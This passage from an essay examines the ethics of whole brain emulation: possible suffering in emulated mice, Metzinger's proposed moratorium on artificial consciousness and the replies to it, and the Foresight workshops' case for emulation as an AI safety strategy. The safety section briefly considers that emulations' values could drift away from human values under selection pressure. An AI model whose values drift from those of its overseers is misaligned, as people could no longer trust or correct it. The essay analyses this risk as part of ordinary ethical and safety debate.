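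Existential risk carries the most weight in this list because the stakes are so large. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, cutting its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Almost any laboratory harm looks small beside a few such reductions. But emulation could also create new dangers, including the mass torture that Hanson describes, and the same arithmetic applies to them. The size of the stakes therefore supports emulation only if there is some reason to think it lowers the total risk.

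Patrick Mineault's proposal is more modest and closer to being realised. At a 2024 meeting in Berkeley, he suggested building virtual brains from foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of data, in this case recordings of neural activity. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024), the meeting's report, gives his estimate that a million hours of neural data correspond to about a trillion tokens, the fragments of text on which language models train. He thinks nearly enough data may already exist.

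In a virtual brain, a researcher could observe every state, repeat an experiment exactly and remove one part to see what it causes. Mineault also expects less reliance on animals. Because his low-fidelity models might be only simulations, there is less reason to think they would feel anything, but it would also be harder to guess what they felt if they did. Rao's table of risks from the workshop lists *s-risks*, risks of suffering on a very large scale, under low-fidelity emulation, and notes the uncertainty in testing for them.

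### When virtual mice suffer more than live ones

Sparing animals is the easiest benefit to weigh against the harm, because both sides of the scale hold the suffering of mice. Take an invented example. A drug study would make 200 live mice suffer for one hour each. A laboratory cancels it and uses an emulated mouse instead, which has a 5 percent chance of feeling the same hour of suffering. If $M$ is the number of live mice, $p$ the chance that the emulation feels and $N$ the number of runs, the expected harm is equal when

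$$Np = M, \qquad N = \frac{M}{p} = \frac{200}{0.05} = 4{,}000$$

The emulation causes less suffering on average than the live study if it is run fewer than 4,000 times, and more beyond that. Someone who treats the emulation like the original animal, as Sandberg recommends, sets $p$ to 1, which lowers the break-even point to 200 runs. A sceptic who sets $p$ to one in a thousand raises it to 200,000.

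Four thousand runs is not many for software. A team that fitted its model through a million one-hour runs would cause 50,000 hours of suffering on average, 250 times as much as the study it replaced. To break even, the chance that the model feels would have to be one in 5,000. Emulation attracts Hanson because copying is cheap, but running many copies can cause more suffering than the emulation prevents.

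The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the finished model spared 200 mice a year for ten years, the laboratory could make 40,000 runs before the harm to the emulations equalled the harm spared to the mice. Fitting runs may also last seconds of simulated time rather than an hour, which would raise the limit. But a copy with damaged pain circuits might suffer twice as intensely as a healthy mouse, which would halve the original limit to 2,000 runs. If the laboratory went ahead with the live study too, no harm would be spared to offset the emulation's suffering.

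The price of computing might limit the number of runs for a while. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If the cost is proportional to the number of neurons, an emulated mouse would cost roughly $17 to $67 an hour, or $67,000 to $270,000 for four thousand hours. A drug company could pay that today, and the price will probably fall.

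Either nearly all the runs would involve suffering or none would, so at the break-even point of 4,000 runs there would be a 95 percent chance of no suffering and a 5 percent chance of 4,000 hours of it, twenty times as much as in the live study. Someone especially worried about the worst case would stop well before that point.

### Who bears the harm and whether they could agree

In Hanson's future, the failed copies suffer, while later copies and biological humans enjoy the results. The philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad examine this kind of trade-off in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine a company that creates an emulated human, Emma, and defends itself by giving her enough pleasure to outweigh what it did to her. Eric Schwitzgebel calls this hedonic offsetting. Bradley and Saad doubt that the pleasure would cancel the wrong even within one life, and they argue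 that pleasure in one life certainly can't cancel a wrong done in another. A thief doesn't make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger. The many early versions of Emma that the company deletes would receive none of the pleasure meant to offset the harm.

A strict utilitarian would reply that only total welfare matters. Anyone who accepts ordinary animal experiments already accepts that some animals may suffer without compensation to benefit other animals and people. The objection is much stronger against human emulations than against emulated mice, because few people think a laboratory may drive one person mad to make others rich, however many others there are.

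The company might also argue that slowing down would let a less scrupulous rival win. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasons this way, the companies create the race they all fear. They concede that the ethics of such races are difficult, and the argument has some force if a rival really is close behind and would treat its emulations worse.

Consent could make a difference for humans. Hanson suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of revival. He thought they might want to give explicit permission. A dying person could reasonably accept a high risk of a bad result for some chance of living on.

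It is less clear that this person can accept the risk for a damaged copy, or for the thousand that might come before a good one. When Hanson's uploads decide whether to copy themselves, they ask whether the copy would find its life worth living. They can judge this because the copy will share their memories and values, which a faulty scan may fail to preserve. A composite like Emma has no single original who could consent, and a mouse cannot consent at all. Building an emulation that consents would not solve the problem either, because, as Bradley and Saad note, its makers would have to shape its mind before anyone existed who could consent to the shaping.

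### Whether the benefits require faulty copies

The benefits that Hanson and Fowler describe come from emulations that work, so they can justify only as many failures as it takes to produce one. A copy that has gone mad can't work as a lawyer or a scientist. Hanson's method might keep the number of failures low, because he would get models of small units of the brain, such as single cells or synapses, to behave correctly before assembling them. His book recommends speeding up research on cell models, where mistakes presumably hurt nobody. Some faults would still appear only in the assembled brain, probably including his own example, a failure of hormones to regulate emotion.

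Bradley and Saad are more pessimistic. They think there may be no way to train a useful emulation without putting it through millions of subjective years in abnormal states. That may be true of Emma, but an emulation built from a good scan of one brain would start much closer to a working mind and might need far less correction.

The economic benefits may not require emulations at all. Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other forms of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest and finds essentially no overlap with the dates expected for artificial general intelligence. If that is right, other software will be doing the work before any em is available, and few employers would pay $20,000 an hour for an em instead. A similar objection applies to Fowler's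 hopes about hunger and illness, insofar as they depend on having more minds to work on the problems.

Mineault's argument is stronger, because people who want to study a brain need a model of one, though not always of the whole brain. A team interested in vision could model the visual system and leave out the regions involved in pain and fear, which would keep much of the scientific value and remove most of the risk. Researchers studying pain, depression or anxiety couldn't leave those regions out.

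### Chomanski on emulations that work

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski supposes that engineers have found ways to prevent needless suffering in emulations and to detect any that remains, and asks whether creating them would then be acceptable. He worries that they would still live at the mercy of whoever controlled their hardware.

Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from Nicholas Vrousalis. One party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. An emulation needs electricity, a computer and tolerable surroundings, and its owner can withhold all of them. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so more suppliers or tighter limits on the owner's discretion would reduce it. Adults often choose to make themselves vulnerable for a limited time, as when they board a plane. An emulation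 cannot make that choice before it exists, and it may remain vulnerable for its entire existence.

Chomanski tests whether imposing this is wrong by imagining a genie who offers a man named Balthasar a bargain. If he accepts, a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop will become a child with a good chance of a decent life, but the child will carry a device that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it. Chomanski thinks accepting would be permissible in a world where everyone always acts justly, but wrong in a world of selfish people who enjoy cruelty. In the real world, it depends on whether others can give Balthasar self-interested reasons to treat the child well.

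On this view, a decent life for the emulation counts in favour of creating it only if its makers are unlikely to abuse their power. Caplan, however, expects people to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game, as he wrote in a second exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016). Hanson thought Caplan was too confident about this.

Chomanski considers licences for people who want to create humanlike emulations, followed by monitoring and punishment for abuse. He doubts that these would work well, because officials are as fallible as scientists and companies with money at stake might capture the licensing body. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects. Sandberg's idea of giving emulations legal ownership of their own hardware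 faces the same difficulty, since ordinary officials would have to enforce it. Chomanski expects most voters to know and care too little to challenge bad rules.

He prefers to protect emulations through competition. Emulations that earned money could pay a private agency to protect them and switch to another if it served them badly. Agencies would have reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each one would be a possible customer. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes by offering better conditions.

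This plan runs into difficulty if wages fall to about the cost of hardware, as Hanson forecasts, because an emulation would then have little left to spend on protection. Emulations might count security as part of subsistence, since they would fear theft, but they would then be under pressure to buy the cheapest kind. The plan does even less for a faulty copy, which may be unable to complain and earns nothing, so no agency would gain a customer by rescuing it.

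Animal emulations can't sign contracts either, so Chomanski looks for other remedies. Extending animal welfare law to them might achieve little, because the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and some scholars say that the authorities enforce it poorly. He suggests allowing outsiders to sue on behalf of an abused animal emulation and keep part of the damages. This would reward people for finding abuse, but it would also give them a financial interest in abuse taking place. Companies that insured the emulations' makers against liability might limit that temptation. Some jurisdictions could still define abuse narrowly to attract research, and Chomanski says he isn't sure how to prevent this.

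Lawsuits and insurance are the easiest of his proposals to extend to faulty copies, because the victim doesn't have to earn money or speak. But a court would need evidence that the emulated mouse had suffered, and an insurer would need to estimate how likely that was. Both would need a way to detect suffering in software, which Chomanski assumed at the start but which nobody has yet.

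## The proposed moratorium on artificial consciousness and the replies to it

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks research that might produce suffering software should stop until scientists understand what suffering is. His *Artificial Suffering* (2021) proposed a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at or knowingly risks consciousness in artificial systems. He calls such consciousness *synthetic phenomenology*, a term J. Scott Jordan introduced in 1998. The ban would go much further than Sandberg's rule, which would let laboratories continue as long as they treated an emulated animal like a real one.

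### The argument for a ban

Metzinger starts by pointing out that nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware. Nobody therefore knows whether machines will ever become conscious, a situation Metzinger calls *epistemic indeterminacy*.

Metzinger writes that the number of conscious machines might stay at zero for centuries or might come to far exceed the number of humans. He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in experiences that their subjects would avoid if they could. Evolution has already caused one such explosion by producing animals with complex nervous systems. A second might be irreversible, and at most a few million people, such as researchers and regulators, would be responsible for it. Metzinger concludes that it is unethical to take a risk of this size when nobody can calculate it.

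Ignorance alone doesn't justify a ban, because nobody can calculate the benefits of the research either. The argument also needs the premise that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Robin Hanson, who counts lives that people find worth living as a benefit, could accept everything Metzinger says about ignorance and still reject the ban.

The premise about scale applies to early emulations only indirectly. If a team ran an emulated mouse for a million hours, it would create at most 114 years of mouse experience, or about 57 two-year mouse lives. Laboratories already use millions of mice a year. An explosion of suffering would require many people to run emulations for a long time. Early research is dangerous mainly because it makes this possible, since nobody can reliably recall a working model once it is in circulation.

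The 2050 end date is provisional. Metzinger wants a research programme on suffering whose results could end the ban early, extend it or narrow it. He begins it by proposing four conditions that any suffering system must meet. The system must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences pain as its own. It must also be in states that it wants to end. Finally, it must be unable to experience those states as mere representations, a property he calls *transparency*. If engineers could block any one of these conditions, the system could not suffer. They might, for example, build a conscious machine that registered damage without identifying with it. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a machine could keep the useful function of suffering without the experience.

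This solution is of little use for emulation. An emulated mouse inherits whatever self-model and transparency the mouse had, because its makers copy the brain instead of designing one. Engineers would have to find these features before they could remove them, and the result would no longer be a faithful emulation.

### The comparison with impaired infants

Metzinger had made a related argument for years, and Gizmodo quotes a version that it dates to 2003. In the version in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* (Metzinger, 2013), an ethics committee receives a proposal to breed human infants with cognitive, emotional and perceptual deficits. The applicants say that studying these infants would reveal how minds work and might help to cure psychiatric diseases, but any decent committee would refuse.

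Metzinger predicts that the first conscious machines would be in much the same position as these infants. Engineering errors would probably leave them half-blind and half-deaf, with poor control of their bodies. They would keep failing to regulate themselves and might experience these failures as intense negative emotions, which their makers might not recognise. They would also have no representative on an ethics committee.

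The applicants want the deficits, whereas emulation researchers would like to avoid them. A closer comparison might be a fertility clinic with a new technique that will probably produce many damaged children before it produces a healthy one. A committee would refuse that too, so the argument still applies to early human emulations even if the researchers mean well.

The comparison is much weaker for animals. Committees routinely approve the breeding of mice with genetic defects, and under Sandberg's rule they could approve faulty emulated mice on the same terms. Metzinger would object to both. He quotes Peter Singer's principle that equal suffering counts equally, whatever kind of being suffers, and he considers the present treatment of animals indefensible. His case against emulating mice therefore also applies to much existing animal research, and people who accept that research have less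 reason to accept his conclusion.

In 2013 Metzinger also allowed an exception, writing that nobody should create or risk artificial suffering "unless we have good reasons to do so". Advocates who think emulation could reduce hunger or disease would say they have such reasons. The premises of the 2021 argument include a similar exception, but individual projects cannot claim it under the ban itself.

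### Which emulation work the ban would cover

*Artificial Suffering* doesn't discuss brain emulation. On the Sentience Institute's podcast in 2022, the host Michael Dello-Iacovo asked Metzinger whether the moratorium should cover emulations, brain organoids and genetically enhanced humans. Metzinger answered only about organoids, which he thought were a long way from consciousness. Readers therefore have to infer from the moratorium's wording what it would mean for emulation.

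The ban applies to consciousness on "post-biotic" systems, Metzinger's term for systems that blur the line between natural and artificial. Software with the causal structure of a brain fits this description. Projects that *aim* at consciousness would then include any attempt to upload a person so that the person lives on, since an upload that felt nothing would defeat the purpose. They would also include building a brain model to see whether it became conscious.

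The ban would apply to most other whole-brain projects only if they *knowingly risk* creating consciousness. Metzinger told the Sentience Institute that he meant people who see the risk and don't care. A team that emulates a mouse to test drugs, believing that mice feel and that an accurate copy might too, knowingly takes this risk. So does a team that builds a human emulation to do useful work. Metzinger would not try to forbid research by well-meaning people who create consciousness unexpectedly, partly because he values freedom of research.

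Preserving, slicing and imaging a dead brain and tracing its connectome create nothing that could feel. Models of single cells should also be safe. But Metzinger's moratorium covers research that risks consciousness "indirectly", which might include mapping a mouse brain in order to emulate it. A ban on mapping would be hard to justify because a connectome has many other uses.

Fruit flies are harder to classify. Metzinger told the Sentience Institute that, as far as he knows, insects lack the flexible behaviour that he would take as a sign of consciousness. He also counts a cycle of sleep and waking as a sign, and flies do sleep. He thinks researchers should err on the side of caution, which suggests that the moratorium would cover a complete and accurate fly emulation. Today's fly models are probably too crude to fall under it.

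The word "knowingly" could favor teams that deny the risk. A team that adopts Sandberg's rule admits in writing that its emulated mouse might suffer, which brings the team under the ban, while a team that insists software can't feel could claim that it isn't knowingly risking anything. Regulators could avoid rewarding such denials by asking what a reasonable researcher should have known, as courts do in negligence cases, but Metzinger doesn't suggest this test.

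The ban would still affect emulation after it ended. If teams could not start work on emulating a mouse until 2050, and getting from mouse to human took as long as in Schons's optimistic forecast, a human emulation would arrive in the 2060s.

### Direct replies

Direct replies to Metzinger from emulation researchers seem to be rare. The clearest came from Sandberg in New York in 2013, eight years before the moratorium paper. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg cited Metzinger's view that developing software that can suffer would be deeply unethical, but argued that researchers could build brains morally if they were careful and compassionate.

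Sandberg's reply to the argument about infants challenges its prediction. Metzinger himself writes that empirical premises "can be made false". If researchers gave every early emulation effective painkillers and decent surroundings, the first conscious machines might not suffer as Metzinger predicts. But Sandberg's measures work only if researchers can tell what is wrong with an emulation, and Metzinger expects that in many cases they could not.

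*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies to the moratorium itself, though it comes from outside emulation research. It calls the proposal unsound as formulated because the proposal rests on a category error, ascribing to one kind of thing a property that belongs to another. It also presents Metzinger as arguing that conscious artefacts would cause an explosion of human-like suffering. This overstates his claim, which is that an explosion might happen and that machines might suffer in ways humans can't imagine. If the alleged error is to treat machines as though they could feel like people, it is least clearly an error for emulations, because they copy the organisation of a brain that does feel.

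Chomanski mentions Metzinger's call for a ban but does not try to refute it. If engineers could detect and prevent needless suffering, as Chomanski assumes, Metzinger would have much less reason to call for one.

### Welfare rules and permission in stages

The remaining replies are inferences from positions that people took for other reasons. Animal emulations are expected to come before human ones, and an advocate could turn that order into a system of permissions. A laboratory could then emulate a mouse only after fly emulations had raised no concerns, and a human only after mouse emulations had raised none.

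Metzinger also expects to relax the rules gradually, but he wants evidence of safety before the work begins. He told the Sentience Institute that if researchers identified a necessary condition for consciousness, they could exempt any kind of system that didn't meet it. A good reason for this more cautious order is that a fly emulation showing no distress is weak evidence about whether a mouse emulation will suffer, especially if nobody knows what distress in software looks like.

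But emulations may find it almost impossible to pass his test. If consciousness requires a certain way of processing information, a good emulation of a conscious animal will have it, because its makers have copied the processing. It could be exempt only if consciousness also required something that software lacks. Metzinger mentions one candidate, Margaret Boden's suggestion that only systems with a metabolism can be conscious. No emulation can suffer if she is right, but otherwise better theories of consciousness might strengthen the case for banning emulations, even if they justified allowing other kinds of AI. Metzinger could then support lifting the ban only if researchers learned to keep emulations from suffering, or if he found the reasons for creating them good enough.

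Other advocates would rely on welfare rules without a ban, as Sandberg does with his rule for virtual animals. Metzinger would probably answer that existing animal rules are a poor model. He describes the treatment of animals as inconsistent and hypocritical, although he credits animal ethics with at least considering the suffering of future animals. Laboratories might accept an obligation to monitor their emulations more readily than an order to close. But inspectors would have to recognise suffering to enforce welfare rules, a problem that a ban avoids.

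### Whether researchers must build emulations to learn what suffers

A ban might also prevent the research that would show whether it was needed. Sandberg thinks only building such systems can settle whether software suffers. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, similarly calls artificial consciousness "indispensable and inevitable" for scientific progress, though in writing about the field in general, not in defense of emulation.

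Metzinger concedes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might cause the first case of it. He would spend more on consciousness research and begin with theory, using evidence from humans and animals. But he told the Sentience Institute that a computational theory of suffering would eventually need testing in the real world, and that somebody would then try to build a suffering robot. He called this a slippery slope. He also worried that terrorists could use such a theory to threaten to torture a billion simulated individuals, and suggested keeping some of the research secret, as virologists have sometimes done.

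Building an emulation probably wouldn't settle whether emulations can feel. If an accurate human emulation reproduces the causes of human speech, it will say it is in pain whenever the original would have, whether or not it feels anything. Metzinger likewise writes that it might be impossible to tell a conscious system from an unconscious one by observation. Researchers could still learn a great deal from an emulation about which circuits produce reports of pain, and that would help them protect later emulations if those do feel. But anyone who doubts that a copy's reports are evidence of feeling would still have no proof that software feels.

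Theory is similarly limited, because experiments on people under anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep can show what consciousness requires in a brain, but not whether a computer could provide it. Sandberg and Metzinger may both overestimate how much their preferred research would settle.

### Whether the work would move elsewhere

People often object to technology bans by arguing that the work will continue in another country, perhaps under less careful researchers. No prominent emulation advocate seems to have made this argument against Metzinger, but he has addressed it. He told the Sentience Institute that someone somewhere will always have an incentive to continue, and that he doesn't expect governments to adopt his proposal. He described the paper as a signpost meant to start a systematic discussion.

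He would still welcome a ban in only one or two regions. If those regions kept high ethical standards and their companies stayed profitable, other countries might copy them. He also wants public funders to refuse projects that aim at machine consciousness, and has complained that the European Union invited grant applications on "inner awareness" in machines.

A funding ban would probably slow emulation more than most AI research, because the field is small and few private backers would pay for a high-fidelity mouse emulation. The low-fidelity version proposed in 2023 would cost about a hundredth as much and could move abroad much more easily. A ban might therefore push researchers from careful scans towards cheaper models, whose inner workings would be harder to compare with an animal's.

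Hanson's 1994 argument that computers get cheaper during a delay also applies to the moratorium. Metzinger could reply that scientists would use the time to learn what suffering is. That reply works only if governments fund the research he wants, since without it computers would be faster in 2050 but scientists would understand suffering no better.

Another objection is that emulation might do enough good to justify some suffering, for instance by making AI safer. Dello-Iacovo asked Metzinger a related question, whether the ban should have an exception for AI that studied its own workings. Metzinger compared this with animal experiments, in which the mice that die never benefit from the medicine, and asked what gives humans the right to make another class of conscious beings suffer for problems that humans caused. He could, however, imagine repealing the ban for a conscious system that never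 suffered and could teach people to suffer less.

A moratorium has some public support. Dello-Iacovo reported a Sentience Institute survey from the previous year in which 58 percent of Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI, though he cautioned that this might not affect how they vote.

### Softer proposals from 2025

By 2025 several groups were asking for care rather than a ban. The company Conscium published an open letter which, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter, calls for responsible approaches to research that could lead to conscious machines. This description does not mention emulations, but it is broad enough to include them. The main difference from Metzinger's proposal is that the letter allows people to deliberately try to make a conscious machine, provided they do so responsibly.

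Elamrani likewise offers six recommendations for developing artificial consciousness responsibly, on the assumption that people will develop it anyway. Elamrani emphasises systems that implement scientific theories of consciousness, such as the theory that a conscious mind makes selected information available to all its parts. Makers of emulations instead copy a brain, and don't need a theory of why it is conscious. General advice about risk applies to both approaches, but a researcher who implements a theory knows which component is supposed to produce experience and can leave it out.

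The Digital Minds Newsletter also reports that the European Union's code of practice under its AI Act lists risks to non-human welfare among those companies should consider. The code is for providers of general-purpose AI models, so it would not normally apply to a laboratory emulating a mouse. In the same year, Henry Markram, who founded the Human Brain Project, and Kamila Markram launched the Open Brain Institute, whose aims include letting users run realistic brain simulations.

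Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, cites the moratorium paper and calls for "exceptional caution and humility", but does not repeat its demand for a ban. He now thinks the most immediate risk is that people will wrongly believe machines are conscious, and he suggests forbidding language models from calling themselves "I". He again discusses organoids and AI but not emulations.

People are more likely to overlook suffering in an emulated mouse brain running without a body than to imagine suffering that isn't there. A chatbot can persuade people that it feels because it talks fluently about feelings, but the mouse brain gives no such signs.

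## Emulation as an AI safety strategy and the place of welfare in it, 2023 to 2025

Two years after Metzinger proposed his moratorium, some researchers who feared dangerous AI began to ask whether they could speed up emulation. They hoped it would help with alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to act on human values. Nobody can write those values down completely, but a copy of a human brain might already have them.

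### Why shorter timelines revived emulation

People who discussed emulation before 2023 generally expected it to take a long time, and had no firm view of when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Many of them then came to expect AGI sooner, according to Foresight Institute's report on the 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire. If AGI came before anyone could align it, it would help to have software minds that were safe for a different reason. Foresight Institute calls this approach "differential technology development", speeding up a protective technology so that it arrives in time to limit the harm from a dangerous one.

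Trustworthy emulations could do alignment research, supervise other AI systems and supply the human judgements that developers use to train those systems. They might also keep humans from falling hopelessly behind AGI. According to Rao, a group planning a new roadmap for the field at a second workshop, in Berkeley in 2024, suggested that emulation could produce entities with superhuman abilities that were "aligned by default".

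The phrase "by default" overstates the case. Few people would trust a randomly chosen person with superhuman abilities, and even a copy of a good person might change. Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued in Berkeley that a successful emulation would start with human values, but that natural selection would act on emulations as it does on other things that copy themselves. Their values could then drift toward whatever their environment favored. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* adds that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances no person has ever faced.

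The Foresight Institute set three conditions for the strategy. AGI must not arrive almost immediately, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the speed-up must not bring other risks or ethical concerns. The suffering of early emulations falls under the last condition, so welfare was, at least formally, part of the strategy from the beginning.

The condition is hard to meet because an emulation will share human values only if it works very much like a human brain, and that likeness is also the main reason to think it could feel. An emulation probably has to resemble a human brain more closely to be trusted than to have feelings. A person in a psychotic state, for example, can suffer badly but could not be trusted to supervise an AI system. A project that starts with a crude model and improves it would therefore pass through a stage when its emulations could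 suffer but could not yet do the work they were made for.

### Welfare at the 2023 workshop

Sandberg and Allison Duettmann, chief executive of the Foresight Institute, chaired a meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire. In his talk, Sandberg urged the field to consider ethics and security early in development. The meeting's report ends with five sets of challenges facing emulation and AI safety, the last of which, ethics and regulation, gets one main paragraph.

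In that paragraph Foresight Institute concedes much of what critics had said. It mentions the ethics of virtual laboratory animals and of invasive procedures on humans. It says that concerns about failed uploads, security holes that expose an emulation's private thoughts, and the mistreatment of conscious emulations are "paramount". It calls for standards for recognising and respecting sentience in non-human beings, and admits that there is no good precedent for such standards. It hopes that learning to recognise sentience in emulations would prepare people to recognise it in other artificial minds.

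All this is closer to Sandberg's position than to a dismissal. But the Foresight Institute doesn't suggest what the standards should contain, who should write them, or whether any experiment should wait until they exist. It also treats failure as something that happens to an uploaded person whose scan goes wrong. The more likely early victims, if there are any, are the thousands of faulty animal emulations that a team discards while fitting a good one.

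Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, gave the talk closest to the subject, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Strategy @ WBE Workshop 2023* (Long, 2023). He contrasted alignment, which aims to make AI go well for humans, with AI welfare, which aims to make it go well for the AI systems. He considered welfare neglected and thought that some AI systems might soon deserve moral consideration. He also suggested that consciousness may not be the only basis for it. He considered emulations the "easy case" because they resemble humans.

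Long's argument works best for accurate emulations of humans. A faulty copy resembles its original less, so the case for its moral status is weaker, though it needn't fail altogether. People with severe brain damage are still moral patients, which suggests that an emulation could also lose a lot and remain one. But a model with frozen synapses and no brain chemistry has lost something different, so the comparison with brain damage is of little help. Anyone who wants emulations for AI safety will still find Long's argument hard to reject, because a copy human enough to be trusted with human values is also accurate enough for the argument to apply.

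Lisa Thiergart, who came from the alignment research programme SERI MATS, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. She thought emulation might be useful for alignment but also counted it among the possible threats. She asked her colleagues to consider the regulatory and moral bottlenecks that could slow alignment progress.

An ethics review that took two years would use up 40 percent of Thiergart's five-year timetable, and many people would want to skip it if the alternative might be human extinction. Thiergart anticipated moral bottlenecks but, at least in Foresight Institute's summary, did not recommend skipping review. The timetable is also a weaker reason to skip a review than it seems. A year later, the Berkeley participants estimated that even the quicker kind of human emulation would take seven years, and the bottlenecks they listed for emulation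 were all technical. On those figures, emulation would have missed Thiergart's deadline even without an ethics review.

Cost creates a similar pressure. Jacob Cannell of the company Vast.ai argued at the workshop that emulation is viable only if it costs no more in total than AGI. Sandberg had predicted that failed human emulations would need expensive long-term care. A developer competing with AGI on price would have a strong incentive not to provide it.

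Participants voted for the projects they found most promising, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000:

- The winner was a survey comparing methods of imaging neurons, synapses and proteins in preserved tissue.
- Second came a plan to find the simplest set of neurons that anyone could upload, check that the copy had kept a memory, and move on to more complex systems.
- Third was a map of the ways in which brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a living brain to a machine, might help with AI safety.

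None of the eight proposals was about detecting or preventing suffering. The sums are too small to be strong evidence of the field's priorities, and two of the choices suit a cautious approach. Imaging dead tissue hurts nobody, and a team that begins with a few cells can make its first mistakes where feeling is least likely. The proposal for a $10 million low-fidelity mouse emulation came sixth. The runner-up's team said it was building ethical considerations into its technical work.

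### The Berkeley risk table

More than sixty people attended the Berkeley workshop in May 2024, and the low-fidelity approach had moved up. The participants compared several routes to aligned AGI, including high-fidelity and low-fidelity emulation. Rao gives their estimates of cost and time, with a warning that they are speculative and that not everyone agreed:

| Emulation | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
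| Low-fidelity mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Low-fidelity macaque | $100 million | 5 to 6 years |
| Low-fidelity human | $1 to 2 billion | 7 years |
| High-fidelity human | $2 to 4 billion | About 10 years of development; about 5 years to construct the first |

The warning was necessary because the working group on low-fidelity emulation estimated 20 years for comprehensive modelling of a human, nearly three times the figure in the table.

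A second table lists benefits and risks. For high-fidelity emulation, the risks are technical difficulty, the chance that AGI arrives first, incomplete early versions, uncertainty about the pace of progress, and the possibility that a partial emulation would help AGI developers. For low-fidelity emulation, they include a lack of data, difficulty covering all the relevant behaviour, and the abuse of humans or AGI by people who hold large datasets and models. They also include s-risks and extra uncertainty in testing for them, with the note "(consciousness?)". The table lists neither s-risks nor the problem of testing for consciousness under high-fidelity emulation.

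This division is strange because a copy built from a detailed scan is the more likely of the two to feel anything. The table includes a warning that early high-fidelity emulations "will lack full complexity", which is the condition that worries critics. But it leaves out the possibility that an incomplete copy might be in distress.

One reasonable explanation for part of the difference is that a high-fidelity model has regions that correspond to those of a real brain, so researchers could check whether its pain circuits were behaving as they do in an injured animal. A network trained to reproduce recordings might have no such regions. In a talk in Berkeley, Janis Hesse of UC Berkeley presented experiments suggesting that conscious perception occurs only while signals flow back from the parts of the brain that make predictions, not while signals from the senses flow forwards. Researchers could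 test for that pattern much more easily in a copied visual system than in a network with an unfamiliar layout.

Easier testing doesn't make high-fidelity emulation the safer choice for the emulations, though. Let $p$ be the chance that a faulty model suffers and $d$ the chance that its makers would notice if it did. The chance of suffering that nobody notices is

$$p(1-d)$$

Suppose a high-fidelity mouse emulation has a 50 percent chance of suffering, and its makers would notice the suffering 80 percent of the time. A low-fidelity emulation has a 5 percent chance of suffering, but its makers would never notice. The chance of unnoticed suffering is then 10 percent for the high-fidelity emulation and 5 percent for the low-fidelity one. These numbers are invented, and others could reverse the order. The Berkeley table reflects the difference in the chance of detection ($d$) but not the difference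 in the chance of suffering ($p$).

Elsewhere in Rao's report, the high-fidelity working group calls its approach "safer than lo-fi" without specifying for whom. Given the purpose of the meeting, the group probably meant safer for humanity, since a closer copy is more likely to share human values. The low-fidelity group acknowledges the ethical implications of simulating human cognition, along with privacy risks and the misuse of data.

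Foresight Institute also announced that it would launch a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity mouse brain emulation, and it was planning a larger programme of grants and a grand prize worth $20 million. It wanted many teams to try different approaches in parallel. That is a sensible way to find out what works, but each team would produce its own series of flawed mouse emulations, using the approach the workshop had just linked to s-risks.

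The organisers had not yet issued the prize rules, so they could easily have required entrants to log the total hours their models ran, to pause a run when certain signals passed a set level, or to share failed versions so that other teams needn't repeat them. Small competitors would have a strong reason to accept such conditions if the prize depended on them, and no law would have to change.

In his Berkeley talk, "Naysayers are Your Unpaid Focus Group", Sandberg went through common arguments against emulation, including ethical concerns, technical limits and the lack of a clear definition of success. He suggested treating critics as people who improve the project for free, and proposed responding with better metrics and benchmarks, technical solutions, and workshops on the ethics and consequences of emulation.

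The idea of a focus group fits the technical critics better than the ethical ones. Someone who doubts that a connectome contains enough information is pointing out a problem that engineers can solve. Metzinger wants the engineers to stop, and better benchmarks would not satisfy him unless they measured suffering. The other participants may not have thought of ethics as an obstacle. The workshop included a survey on the main barrier to emulation research. The named answers in Rao's chart concern funding, expertise, interest, and a shortage of paradigms or start-ups to follow, so anyone who thought the main barrier was moral would have had to choose "other".

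### The 2025 survey of the field

The Berkeley group planning the new roadmap expected it to have chapters on how to define and check success, the main approaches and their timelines, and appendices on subjects from scanning to AI safety. Rao's summary of the plan mentions no chapter on ethics.

Zanichelli and colleagues published the standard survey of the field in September 2025. It was a separate project, but three of the five authors had taken part in the emulation working groups in Berkeley, and Sandberg called it the most useful quantitative update on the roadmap he had seen. They explain in the preface that the survey is mainly technical and so doesn't examine ethical and social questions, consciousness, or whether an emulation would preserve a personality. The survey therefore leaves out the welfare of emulations, but it does mention alignment as one of the motives for building them,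 and by 2025 safety had become a standard reason to do so.

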